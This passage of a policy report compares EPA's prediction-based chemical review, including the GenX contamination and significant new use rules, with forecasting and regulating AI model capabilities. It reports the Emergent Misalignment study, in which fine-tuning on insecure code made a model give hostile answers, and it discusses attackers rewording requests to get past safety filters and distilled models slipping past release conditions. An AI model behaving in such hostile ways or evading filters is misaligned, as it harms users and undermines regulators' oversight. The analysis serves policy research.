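In the early 1990s, EPA and the European Commission compared predictions with test results on a larger scale. European law required companies to submit results from a basic set of tests before selling a new chemical, while EPA mostly relied on prediction. EPA's assessors predicted the properties and toxicity of up to 144 chemicals from the European files, and experts from both sides compared the predictions with the companies' results. EPA published the final report, dated July 1993, in 1994. For most physical properties and for aquatic toxicity, EPA and the Commission counted a prediction as correct if it came within a factor of 10 of the measured value. They agreed on separate criteria for the other properties and effects.

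| Endpoint | Agreement | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Octanol-water partition | About 60% | Worst for classes that the method did not suit |
| Vapour pressure | 63% | Both ways |
| Water solubility | 68% | Both ways |
| Biodegradability | 93% | Few errors, but the two sides measured different things |
| Toxicity of a single swallowed dose | 85% | 20 chemicals rated too mild, 1 too severe |
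| Skin irritation | 82% | 8 irritants missed, 18 false alarms |
| Eye irritation | 78% | 13 irritants missed, 18 false alarms |
| Skin sensitisation (allergy) | 84% | 19 sensitisers missed, 4 false alarms |
| Mutagenicity (genetic damage) | 94% | 6 missed, after the study set aside 12 apparent false alarms |
| General toxicity over 28 days | 57% | 30% rated too mild, 14% too severe |
| Acute toxicity to fish | 82% | 7% rated too mild, 11% too severe |
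| Acute toxicity to water fleas | 71% | 13% rated too mild, 16% too severe |

Some of the high percentages are less impressive than they look. Only 28 of the 140 chemicals in the allergy comparison were sensitisers, so an assessor who answered "no" every time would have scored 80%. EPA scored 84% and missed 19 of the 28. In the detailed results EPA published, its assessors had also predicted low toxicity for 18 of the 21 chemicals that European regulators had classified as harmful or toxic if swallowed. But EPA did not normally predict allergies or single-dose poisoning and did so only for this study.

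EPA did routinely predict general toxicity from repeated exposure, the harm that matters most to a worker beside a degreasing tank, but agreement was lowest for this harm. Its assessors rated 41 chemicals too mild, although in 23 of those cases they had said "low" and the animal study supported only "low-moderate". For mutagenicity, the assessors and the tests disagreed on 21 chemicals, but the 94% agreement figure leaves out 12 of those disagreements, which the study attributed to European tests that were insensitive to certain chemical families. That explanation may well be right, but counting all 21 would lower the agreement to about 85%.

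The predictions had one clear advantage over the tests, because they covered harms outside the European test set. EPA's assessors suspected 66 chemicals of causing such harms, including cancer, birth defects and nerve damage. Nobody had tested for those effects, so the study could not establish whether the assessors were right. The Commission still called the number "a considerable source of disquiet" and suggested filling the gaps in its test requirements.

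EPA judged that its approach identified chemicals that needed further scrutiny but was weaker at predicting the exact type and level of harm. EPA suggested asking for a repeated-dose study when it expected moderate or higher exposure. In the same report (EPA 1993), the Commission praised the predictions for biodegradability and aquatic toxicity but rejected prediction as a general replacement for tests. Twelve national authorities ran the European system, and the Commission doubted that they could all reproduce the judgement of one experienced team in Washington.

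The Commission also set out conditions under which predictions might count. Under one, a company could accept a prediction that classified its chemical as dangerous, but could not use a prediction to avoid classification. This rule fits the results for allergies, where 9 of EPA's 13 positive predictions were correct but the lack of a positive prediction was much less informative.

### Do the errors lean toward caution?

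GAO criticised EPA's models in 2005 for being unreliable, especially on general health effects. EPA officials replied that the models were screening tools for finding chemicals that deserved a closer look, and that they were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard. Charles Auer, who ran the EPA office responsible, made the same defence to Black (2005, *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation*). EPA officials also told GAO that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory use.

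The joint study supports EPA's reply for toxicity to fish and for skin irritation, but for general toxicity the models underestimated the hazard more often than they overestimated it. This matters because most chemicals at the time never went beyond the first screening. A false alarm led to a second look that could correct it, but if the models wrongly rated a chemical as mild, EPA might not look again until workers fell ill.

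More test data would improve the predictions, but companies often claim their data is confidential. GAO reported that EPA could not share such data with foreign governments trying to validate similar models. In the epoxide example, two of the seven chemicals used to fit the line are unnamed in EPA's public table, so outsiders cannot check them.

EPA has since begun to replace some predictions with laboratory tests that do not use animals. In June 2026 it added 13 methods to its approved list, the first update since 2021 (National Law Review, *EPA Updates New Approach Methods to Replace Animal Testing for Chemical Assessments*, 2026). The new methods include an eye test on reconstructed human cells and combinations of tests for skin allergies, two areas where the 1993 predictions missed many hazards. The scientists quoted in *Zeldin revives push to phase out animal testing* (Borst, 2026) say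 such methods are cheaper than animal tests but more limited.

A method that EPA announced that August still depends on analogues. Technicians expose a model of human airway tissue to two well-known surfactants, the cleaning agents in soaps and detergents. EPA will use the concentrations that irritate the tissue to judge how much new surfactants with similar electrical charges might irritate the lungs (National Law Review, 2026). A reviewer has to decide whether a new surfactant is similar enough to one of the two, even though the tissue may resemble a human lung more closely than a rat's lung does.

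### Forecasting a model's abilities

AI developers can predict one property of a large model very well before they train it. This is its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

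N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times the computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81.

The result depends on the fit, much as it does for the epoxides. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data and estimated the first number at about 1.82. If they are right, no model of this kind could reach a loss of 1.81 at any size. The larger difficulty for a regulator is that even a perfect forecast of the loss does not show whether the model can break into a company's network.

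Forecasts of test scores are more useful but less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. On another task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, used smaller models to forecast the scores of models trained with ten times the computation. The forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score across many tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks. The second figure matters more to a regulator, who usually worries about individual tasks.

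Later work has produced both better forecasts and more reasons for doubt. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted two larger models' scores on four multiple-choice tests to within 2 points, using small models that needed about 1% as much computation. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment's setup could completely alter the pattern.

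Even predicting which of two similar models will be better can be difficult. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained small models on different collections of text to predict which collection would produce the better large model. Rankings based on models with 150 million parameters correctly identified the better collection at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons. That is accurate enough to save a developer money, but about one prediction in five was still wrong after a fairly small increase in model size.

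Other researchers have forecast capability from related models instead of one developer's small ones. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2025) used models' release dates and their ratings in head-to-head comparisons to predict that the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about 6 percentage points too high. For a safety decision, overestimating capability is better than underestimating it, but the method could just as easily have underestimated it. The researchers warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method ignored recent gains from giving models more computing time to work on each problem.

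### Abrupt gains

A forecast is most likely to fail when small models score close to zero and a larger one suddenly succeeds, because the small models' scores show no trend to extrapolate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) collects many examples.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in ability often result from how a test is scored. Suppose a tester gives credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will produce the whole answer about 11% of the time, if the errors are independent. At 95% per digit, it will succeed about 60% of the time. The skill improved gradually, and a tester who had counted correct digits could have anticipated the improvement.

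This helps a forecaster who can find a gradual measure, but it does not make the jump harmless. An attacker who needs ten correct steps in a row gains very little from a model that gets only six right, so the regulator must also consider whether a model can get the whole answer right.

Developers can also look for early signs of an ability by giving a small model extra training on the relevant task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this made the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases they could predict when it would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computation. The method could give useful warning, but only of dangers that someone has already identified.

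Chance may limit any forecast of a model's capabilities from similar models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, the models split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not, and larger models were more likely to have learned it. If a company trains its largest model only once, the best possible forecast might therefore be a probability, such as a 30% chance that the model has a given skill.

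### Theory and tested examples

EPA's fish predictions work as well as they do partly because toxicologists understand why log Kow matters. Scientists found in the 1890s that a substance's power to anaesthetise aquatic organisms depended on how well it dissolved in oil compared with water, according to a 2004 report from the Danish EPA. Any chemical that builds up in cell membranes will have at least this effect. Log Kow alone explains about half the variation in toxicity to fish among unrelated industrial chemicals. The theory also gives reviewers reason to worry about molecules with reactive groups, which can do damage in other ways.

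A model's general ability is probably the closest AI equivalent of log Kow. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared roughly 100 public models and found that a few underlying measures accounted for most of the differences in their scores. This pattern is useful, but there is no accepted explanation of why a given amount of general ability should be enough to plan a cyberattack. Without one, it is difficult to recognise the AI equivalent of endrin, a model whose special training makes it far better at one dangerous task than its general scores suggest. Researchers who study the inner workings of models may eventually find an explanation, but they cannot yet determine a model's abilities from its parameters.

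The test data available for comparison are also weaker for AI models than for chemicals. EPA's scientists measured the toxicity of more than 800 chemicals in one species, the fathead minnow. AI evaluators have scores for many models, but differences in elicitation make the scores hard to compare. Companies don't publish some of the most relevant results, especially those on weapons and hacking.

The most serious difference concerns the applicability domain. A new chemical often falls between chemicals that toxicologists have already tested, so a reviewer can interpolate. But developers build a frontier model to be more capable than any before it, so a forecast has to extrapolate beyond the existing data. Predicting from similar models is much safer when the new model is a smaller or cheaper version of one that evaluators have already examined.

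### The "similarly safe or safer" model

The EU's Code of Practice already lets developers rely on similar models. Under an appendix to its safety and security chapter, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular systemic risk. The company can then release the model without the independent outside evaluation it would otherwise need for that risk.

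The reference model will normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, and the company will normally have judged its risks acceptable. The company must also know a good deal about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which in practice makes its own earlier models easier to use as references. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur with the new model, or know of any difference likely to increase the risk. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks.

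These limits are sensible. The ban on higher scores keeps the comparison roughly within the range evaluators have already tested, so it can't be used for a clearly more capable model. The company also has to run some benchmarks on the new model itself, which gives it more direct evidence than EPA often has for a new chemical. Requiring a full outside evaluation for every small update would take evaluators away from the models that need them most.

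Predicting capability from similar models is weakest where it assumes that models with similar scores will behave alike. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The altered model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, which the original did not. Its developer would have known about the extra training but might not have foreseen the result, and a benchmark of programming or chemistry knowledge could easily have missed it. Like a carbamate that has lost its defining group, the altered model was closely related to the original but behaved quite differently.

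The Code also lets a company use the comparison to avoid scrutiny, which the Commission was reluctant to accept for chemicals in 1993. A stricter version would require some outside check even when a model resembles a safe one, and would let resemblance to a dangerous model trigger an outside evaluation. For small updates, an evaluator could run a short set of tests chosen without the developer's involvement. Regulators could then record how often "similarly safe" models turned out to be more dangerous than their reference models, as EPA and the Commission did for 144 chemicals.

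## GenX and other PFAS replacements

For decades DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. PFOA is one of the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a family of thousands of chemicals whose carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that many hardly break down in nature. By the early 2000s scientists had found PFOA in wildlife and human blood, and it had contaminated drinking water near DuPont's plant in West Virginia.

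EPA set up a voluntary phase-out of PFOA in 2006. Companies that joined, including DuPont, promised to cut PFOA in their emissions and products by 95% by 2010 and to work towards eliminating it by 2015, according to Wastewater Digest's *EPA, DuPont Agree to Lower PFOA Limit in Water*. DuPont therefore needed a replacement and chose a smaller molecule now known as GenX. The John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, explains that people expected GenX to build up less in the body because it has six carbon atoms where PFOA has eight.

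### What EPA suspected in 2009

In 2008 DuPont sent EPA premanufacture notices for an acid and its ammonium salt, both now called GenX. Water regulators call the acid HFPO-DA. DuPont supplied far more data than most applicants. EPA's *Consent Order and Determinations Supporting Consent Order* lists 28-day studies in rats and mice, several tests for genetic damage, and short tests on fish, water fleas and algae.

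DuPont had also measured how quickly rats cleared a single dose of GenX. Males took 12 to 28 hours and females 4 to 8 hours. These results were weak evidence that people would clear it quickly, because female rats also clear PFOA within hours, yet PFOA stays in human blood for years.

EPA and the scientists who ran the 28-day rat study disagreed about its results. The scientists concluded that male rats could swallow 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day without harm. They considered the changes they saw to be normal adaptation and within the usual range for the laboratory's animals. EPA's reviewer noted fewer red blood cells and heavier livers, and put the harmless dose at 0.3 milligrams per kilogram, a hundred times lower.

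EPA also reasoned from two similar chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, the latter once common in stain repellents. Both had harmed development and reproduction in animals. EPA thought GenX had a "less toxic profile" than either, but it expected GenX to persist in the environment and thought companies might use it widely in place of PFOA. It concluded that it lacked the information to evaluate GenX properly, that GenX might present an unreasonable risk, and that substantial amounts might reach people and the environment. These findings met the test for a section 5(e) order, which was stricter before 2016. In January 2009 EPA and DuPont signed a consent order that allowed production under restrictions while DuPont ran more tests.

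### What the order required

Workers who might touch the two substances had to wear gloves. Those who might breathe them in also had to wear respirators, unless DuPont kept the concentration in workplace air at or below 0.01 milligrams per cubic metre. EPA had no such limit for GenX, so it used the limit that industrial hygienists recommended for PFOA's ammonium salt. The agency wanted to "level the playing field" so that the replacement could enter the market.

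DuPont also had to capture 99% of the two substances from its wastewater and air emissions, and destroy or recycle what it captured. It could sell the substances only to customers who did the same.

DuPont had to do more testing as its total output grew. Before passing a first limit, it had to submit studies of how rats and mice absorb and clear repeated doses, whether the chemical harms reproduction, and what it does to birds, young fish and water fleas. The first two studies were due at that limit or two years after production began, whichever came later. Before passing a second limit, DuPont had to submit a 90-day toxicity study and a long-term cancer study. If EPA judged a study invalid, DuPont could not exceed the limit until it had repeated the study or persuaded EPA that it was valid.

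Tying the tests to production limits was sensible, since DuPont would not have to run the most expensive studies for a product that failed to sell. But the public version of the order omits those limits as confidential, so outsiders could not tell when the tests were due.

The 99% rule had a different weakness because it limited the share of the chemical that could escape, not the amount. A plant that handled 10 tonnes a year could release 100 kilograms and still comply. That is enough to bring 10 trillion litres of clean water up to the limit EPA later set for drinking water.

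### GenX in the Cape Fear River

DuPont made GenX at Fayetteville Works, a plant beside the Cape Fear River in North Carolina. Wilmington, a city of about 120,000 people, lies 100 miles downstream. In 2015 DuPont transferred the plant to Chemours, a company it had just spun off.

Researchers, including some from EPA, reported GenX in the river that same year. In late 2016, Mei Sun and colleagues reported measurements from the region's drinking-water plants. They found that in 2013, river water entering a treatment plant downstream of Fayetteville Works contained an average of 631 nanograms of GenX per litre (631 parts per trillion), and that the plant removed very little of it.

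Most residents learned of this only in June 2017, when Wilmington's newspaper, the *StarNews*, reported the findings. The National Sea Grant Law Center estimates that about 200,000 people were affected in New Hanover County, which includes Wilmington.

Much of the GenX came from a part of the plant that did not make it for sale. In its complaint against Chemours, EPA (2026) says the Nafion area, which makes ion-exchange membranes and other fluorinated products, generates a compound that turns into GenX on contact with water. According to the complaint, this area had been releasing GenX into the river since it opened in 1980, almost three decades before DuPont told EPA about its new chemical. Workers captured wastewater from the unit that made GenX as a product and sent it off-site for disposal, but wastewater from the Nafion area went into the river until at least November 2017.

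North Carolina sued Chemours in September 2017 and partly suspended the plant's discharge permit that November, citing "misrepresentations and inadequate disclosures". Chemours cut the pipe from the Nafion area one day before the suspension took effect. In a 2019 settlement, it agreed to supply clean water to affected households with private wells and to cut its GenX air emissions by 99.9% (North Carolina DEQ, *Chemours Consent Order*, for the emissions cut). GenX already in the ground remained there after the wastewater stopped. EPA still found GenX at two outfalls when it sampled the plant's discharges in April 2019, according to the complaint (Justice Department, 2026).

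### How the safe dose changed

Residents wanted to know whether 631 parts per trillion was dangerous. In June 2017 state health officials suggested that people could safely drink water with about 71,000 parts per trillion, but a month later they lowered the figure to 140.

EPA published a draft assessment in November 2018 and a final one in October 2021. To calculate a safe daily dose, toxicologists take a dose that has little or no effect in animals, convert it to a human equivalent, and divide the result to allow for uncertainty. People may be more sensitive than mice, for example, or a longer study might have found harm at a lower dose. The last row of the table uses the same formula for both assessments.

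| | 2018 draft | 2021 final |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dose, as a human equivalent (mg per kg per day) | 0.023 | 0.01 |
| Divisor for uncertainty | 300 | 3,000 |
| Safe daily dose (mg per kg per day) | 0.00008 | 0.000003 |
| Matching level in drinking water (parts per trillion) | about 340 | about 13 |

The safe dose fell by a factor of about 27 (0.00008 ÷ 0.000003). Most of the change came from the divisor, which EPA raised tenfold because it had become less confident that the existing studies would reveal every effect. The rest came from rounding and from a lower starting dose, which EPA used after pathologists re-examined the animals' livers.

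The water levels follow EPA's usual method. A breastfeeding woman may drink 0.0469 litres of water a day for each kilogram she weighs, and EPA assumes that only 20% of her exposure comes from water. Dividing the final assessment's daily dose of 0.000003 milligrams per kilogram by 0.0469 and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.0000128 milligrams per litre, or 12.8 parts per trillion, which EPA rounds to 10. The average that Sun and colleagues measured was almost twice the level that the draft implies by this method, and 63 times the rounded level from the final assessment.

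In *New EPA GenX toxicity standard highlights need to regulate PFAS pollution*, the Southern Environmental Law Center expected that the change would qualify more well owners near the plant for filters at Chemours' expense.

In April 2024 EPA set a legal limit of 10 parts per trillion for HFPO-DA (GenX) in public drinking water and gave water systems until 2029 to meet it. In May 2026 it proposed to withdraw that limit. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Changes to PFAS Drinking Water Rules* (2026), EPA gives only a procedural reason, which is that it wrote the rule before completing a decision that the law requires first. The proposal therefore does not rest on new evidence that GenX is safer than previously thought.

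Water utilities and industry groups have also challenged the limit in court. In January 2026, a federal appeals court refused EPA's request to strike down the limit without a full hearing, and the court heard arguments on 18 September, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA had not finalized its withdrawal by 21 November, so the limit was still law.

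### Did the prediction fail?

The consent order for GenX shows that EPA expected the chemical to persist, suspected long-term harm, and asked for a cancer study. This contradicts the account that EPA compared GenX with an older chemical and wrongly concluded that it was safe. According to a letter from the North Carolina Governor's Office (2026) to the Justice Department, EPA linked GenX in 2022 to cancer and to effects on the liver, kidneys, immune system and development.

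EPA's ranking of PFOA as more harmful than GenX has also held up so far. In 2024 it set the safe daily dose of PFOA at 0.00000003 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a hundredth of its figure for GenX, so PFOA is the greater concern at equal doses. If GenX also leaves the human body faster, less of it will build up at the same daily intake, which supports the case for the replacement. But people in Wilmington drank GenX every day, so their bodies could not clear it completely.

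EPA was less successful at judging how much GenX would be too much. Its safe dose fell sharply between 2018 and 2021, and the workplace limit it borrowed in 2009 relied on research on PFOA, which EPA later found to be far more toxic than it had thought. Errors in assessing an analogue can thus carry over to the new chemical. The order's testing requirements, however, worked as intended. EPA based both safe doses on liver damage found in a mouse reproduction study that the order had required. DuPont finished that study in 2010, but EPA did not set a final safe dose until 2021.

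The exposure estimate was worse. EPA calculated how much acid vapour up to 20 workers might inhale, with a worst case of 230 milligrams a day, and estimated releases to air and water. For the wastes, it relied on DuPont's statement that the company collected them and sent them to an incinerator. That description fits the unit that made GenX for sale but leaves out the Nafion area, which was the more important source for people downstream.

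DuPont may have withheld information that EPA needed. EPA's *Chemours Settlement Summary* (2026) lists an incomplete premanufacture notice among the violations, and North Carolina's letter specifies that the missing details concerned environmental releases and worker exposure. Because of the settlement, no court will test these allegations at trial. If they are true, EPA made its estimate without information that the law required DuPont to provide.

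Even a perfect estimate might not have brought the Nafion area under the order, because the order exempted GenX produced "without separate commercial intent" as a by-product. The exemption follows EPA's general rules for new chemicals. Chemical reactions often produce traces of many unwanted substances, and companies would have to send EPA a huge number of notices if each one needed its own review. But at Fayetteville Works, the order required 99% capture of GenX from one building and exempted GenX from another, even though the river carried both to Wilmington.

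EPA could have closed this gap in its 2009 order by requiring DuPont to report every source of GenX at its plants, including processes that made it only as a by-product. Controlling the by-product might have required a change to the water permit instead, but EPA could have used the order to tell state officials what to look for. The permit required monthly monitoring for PFOA, which DuPont was phasing out, but did not mention GenX, its replacement.

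### Nobody checked the 99%

EPA inspected Fayetteville Works for compliance with TSCA in late June 2017, more than eight years after signing the order and weeks after the story broke in Wilmington. The agency's Inspector General later found that inspectors had not enforced the GenX limit because they did not know about it, according to WRAL's *EPA report*. The headquarters office that negotiated the order had apparently not made sure that inspectors knew its terms.

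The Inspector General did not examine whether DuPont or Chemours had broken the order. EPA's complaint alleges that Chemours calculated its capture rate with a mass-balance model, which compares the amount of a chemical entering a process with the amount leaving it, and that the model used unsupported assumptions. Chemours did not update the model when it added places where GenX could enter wastewater at its West Virginia plant. EPA concludes that Chemours cannot show whether it captures 99%, which does not prove that it captures less.

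Better controls were possible. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2021), which led litigation against Chemours, reported that GenX had been undetectable in nearly all treated water discharges from the plant since the 2019 controls. According to WRAL, Chemours has said that its new equipment destroys 99.999% of PFAS emissions. Before 2017, the company had little legal pressure to install such equipment for the Nafion area, because the federal order did not cover the by-product and the state did not know to ask about it.

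In June 2026 the federal government and Chemours proposed a settlement worth at least $450 million across several plants. It includes a $22.5 million civil penalty and lets Chemours continue making PFAS (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450 million*, 2026). North Carolina objected, pointing out in a letter that the agreement would raise the capture requirement for GenX at Fayetteville Works to 99.5% without necessarily reducing the plant's current releases, and would provide no drinking-water relief in the state. In September Chemours agreed in a separate deal to pay $455 million to North Carolina and several local governments (Casey, Sorg and Woolverton, *Chemours to Pay $455 Million for Fayetteville Works Contamination*, 2026). That money, which may pay for filters and new water supplies, comes nine years after the public learned of the contamination.

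### Replacing one PFAS with another

GenX is one of hundreds of substitutes for PFOA and similar chemicals that EPA has reviewed since 2000. In 2021, EPA said it had also granted more than 600 low-volume exemptions for PFAS, which gave chemicals made in small yearly amounts a shorter review. These totals don't show how many of the substances are harmful or how many companies went on to make them.

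The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that reviewing each chemical separately encourages a cycle in which a company slightly alters a suspect molecule and starts again. The history of PFOA and its replacement, GenX, partly supports this. By the time regulators had good evidence about GenX, factories depended on it. Regulating all PFAS as one class would break the cycle, but it would also treat a chemical that leaves the body within days like one that stays for years, which would give companies less reason to look for a safer PFAS. Some uses of PFAS also have no good substitute.

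In June 2023, EPA tried a middle course by announcing a framework for new PFAS. Reviewers first ask whether a chemical is likely to persist, build up in living things and be toxic. If so, the requirements depend on exposure. A company that will use the chemical in a closed system, as some semiconductor factories do, may need only basic data on the chemical's physical properties before starting. If the company expects some releases, EPA generally also wants studies of how the body absorbs and clears the chemical. EPA is strictest with products that people spray on carpets or clothes, which it would normally keep off the market unless further tests answered its concerns.

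Under the framework, DuPont would probably have had to run some of the GenX studies before production instead of after reaching a production limit, which would have been a real improvement in hazard testing. But the framework covers chemicals that companies submit for review, so it would not by itself have stopped an older process from releasing the same substance as a by-product. It is also guidance, not a regulation, so EPA can depart from it without the public consultation required to change a rule. EPA's December 2024 rule has more legal force. It made new PFAS ineligible for low-volume exemptions, so a company must now go through the full review even if it plans to make only a small amount.

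### Routes around a condition on an AI model

Suppose a regulator suspects, from tests on an earlier model, that a new AI model could help an amateur break into hospital networks. The regulator lets the developer release the model on condition that filters block such requests. The suspicion is correct and the filters work. But the developer also sells a smaller model trained on the large one's answers, which has learned much of the same skill. If the condition names only the large model, it does not cover the smaller one, just as the GenX restrictions did not cover the Nafion area. The regulator would do better to attach the condition to the capability and require the developer to list every model and internal system that might have it.

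A promise to block 99% of dangerous requests would need the same scrutiny as DuPont's promise to capture 99% of GenX. If users made a million such requests, 10,000 would get through, and a determined attacker could keep rewording a request until it succeeded. The developer might calculate the 99% from its own test questions and never update them as attackers changed their methods. An outside evaluator should therefore test the filters in use, and test them again whenever the developer changes the model or how people can access it. The evaluator also has to know that the 99% condition exists, because EPA's inspectors did not know about DuPont's.

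Outsiders would find it harder to catch a failure with AI than with a chemical. University researchers discovered how much GenX was in the Cape Fear River without needing permission from Chemours, because anyone with a good laboratory can test river water. Outside researchers can test a public AI model in much the same way, but they cannot see what a developer's staff or its own AI agents do with an unreleased one. For unreleased models, the regulator would need a right to inspect usage records and run its own tests.

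## Rules for significant new uses

Solvent K's consent order does not bind other companies, so a rival could make the solvent in open tanks, give its workers no respirators and tell EPA nothing. EPA closes this gap with a significant new use rule (SNUR), which lists uses of a chemical that nobody has started yet. Anyone who wants to start one must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand and wait for a new review.

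### How EPA writes a SNUR

After EPA issues a section 5(e) order, it has 90 days to begin writing a SNUR or decide that it does not need one, Beveridge & Diamond explain. It publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues the final rule. Section 5(a)(2) of TSCA requires EPA to consider all relevant factors when it decides whether a use is a significant new one. EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (25-1.5e)* (2025), a proposal covering several dozen chemicals, lists the four that the statute names:

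1. the amount of the chemical that companies are likely to make and process
2. how far the use changes the type or form of exposure for people or the environment
3. how far the use increases the size and duration of that exposure
4. how companies are likely to make, process, distribute and dispose of the chemical

All four factors concern exposure more than hazard. EPA also considers what it knows about toxicity, but it can list a use without first finding that the use is dangerous. EPA decides whether it is dangerous later, if a company asks to start the use.

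The company's notice works much like a PMN. The company does not have to run new tests, but EPA warns that a notice without test data is more likely to lead to restrictions. EPA estimates that a notice costs a large company about $45,000, including a $37,000 fee, and a small one $14,500. The company cannot begin the new use until EPA has made a finding and imposed any restrictions the finding requires.

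EPA can also shorten the list of uses that require notice. EPA's *Modification of Significant New Use Rules of Certain Chemical Substances* (2025) proposed to let companies adopt some uses without notice because EPA had already reviewed them for another applicant. The agency published a final rule of this kind on 10 November 2026, according to National Law Review (2026).

EPA may issue a SNUR even for a chemical it has cleared, as in its *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2024), because it clears a chemical for the uses it has considered. If it cleared a dye for sealed printer cartridges, for example, it may know very little about the effects of spraying the dye on a wall.

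### One rule from 2026

EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (25-1.5e)* (2026) finalised SNURs for 29 chemicals in May. One of them, which EPA tracks as P-23-16, is an alcohol that may irritate the skin and eyes, cause skin allergies and damage particular organs. EPA already had an order with the company that submitted the PMN. The SNUR takes the protections in that order and treats the absence of any of them as a significant new use. Every maker and processor must therefore notify EPA before it does any of the following:

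- lets exposed workers go without skin protection, or without a respirator that cuts what they breathe in at least tenfold
- leaves out the required hazard warnings
- uses the chemical at 1% or more by weight in a consumer product, or at more than 2% in an industrial or commercial one
- releases enough to bring a river above 230 parts per billion

For a factory on a small river that carries 100 million litres a day, the last limit works out at 23 kilograms a day.

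Suppose a second company wants to sell a household cleaner containing 3% of P-23-16. It never signed anything with EPA, but it must still send a notice and wait. If it reduces the amount to 0.5% and follows the other terms, it can start without sending a notice.

Whether the rule covers the cleaner also depends on when it was launched. EPA set the cut-off at 3 November 2025, the day it published the proposal. A company that launched the 3% cleaner in December 2025 would have had to stop on 21 July 2026, when the rule took effect, and then apply. Without the cut-off, companies could defeat a proposed rule by rushing to start the use while EPA was still reading comments. But if the cleaner had been on sale before 3 November and was still on sale when EPA finished the rule, EPA would have had to leave that use out of the rule.

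Some of the rules are harder to follow because EPA keeps part of them confidential. For another chemical in the same batch, the public text omits the permitted concentration in consumer products. A company can learn a confidential limit only by showing EPA that it genuinely intends to make or process the chemical.

### Many rules and few notices

Beveridge & Diamond counted 64 final and 56 proposed SNURs from EPA in the first half of 2026. On 24 July, EPA issued a final SNUR for a type of carbon nanotube (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)*) and proposed SNURs for 27 other chemicals (CIRS, 2026, *US EPA Proposes Significant New Use Rules for 27 Chemical Substances*). It issued more final rules on 15 October (National Law Review), proposed another batch on 2 November, and issued further final rules on 5 November.

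Companies seldom ask to start a listed use. SNURs cover more than 1,000 chemicals, yet EPA received only 55 notices in the five fiscal years from 2020 to 2024, 23 of them in a single year. EPA cites the low numbers as evidence that the rules impose little burden. They could also mean that companies give up on new uses to avoid the cost and the wait, or that some start without notifying EPA. EPA's inspectors did not know about the GenX order for eight years, so the low number of notices is weak evidence that companies are complying.

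### Inhance and the meaning of "new"

Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, has used the same process since 1983 to treat plastic containers with fluorine, which forms a barrier that stops chemicals leaking through the walls. EPA proposed a SNUR for a group of long-chain PFAS in 2015 and finalised it in 2020. Neither version listed fluorination among the industries that the rule might affect, and at the time EPA and Inhance did not know that the process created PFAS.

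EPA began investigating after somebody found PFAS in an insecticide stored in one of Inhance's containers. In March 2022 it told the company to change the process or halt it, but Inhance did neither. That December Inhance sent EPA significant new use notices, while denying that the SNUR applied to it. A year later EPA ordered Inhance to stop making nine PFAS. It found that three of them, including PFOA, presented an unreasonable risk, and that the other six might. Inhance said the orders would bankrupt it.

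A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out both orders in March 2024 in *Inhance Technologies, L.L.C. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Wilson, 2024). The decision depended on the meaning of "new". EPA argued that a use is new if the agency did not previously know about it. Inhance argued that a use is new only if it has recently begun, and the court agreed.

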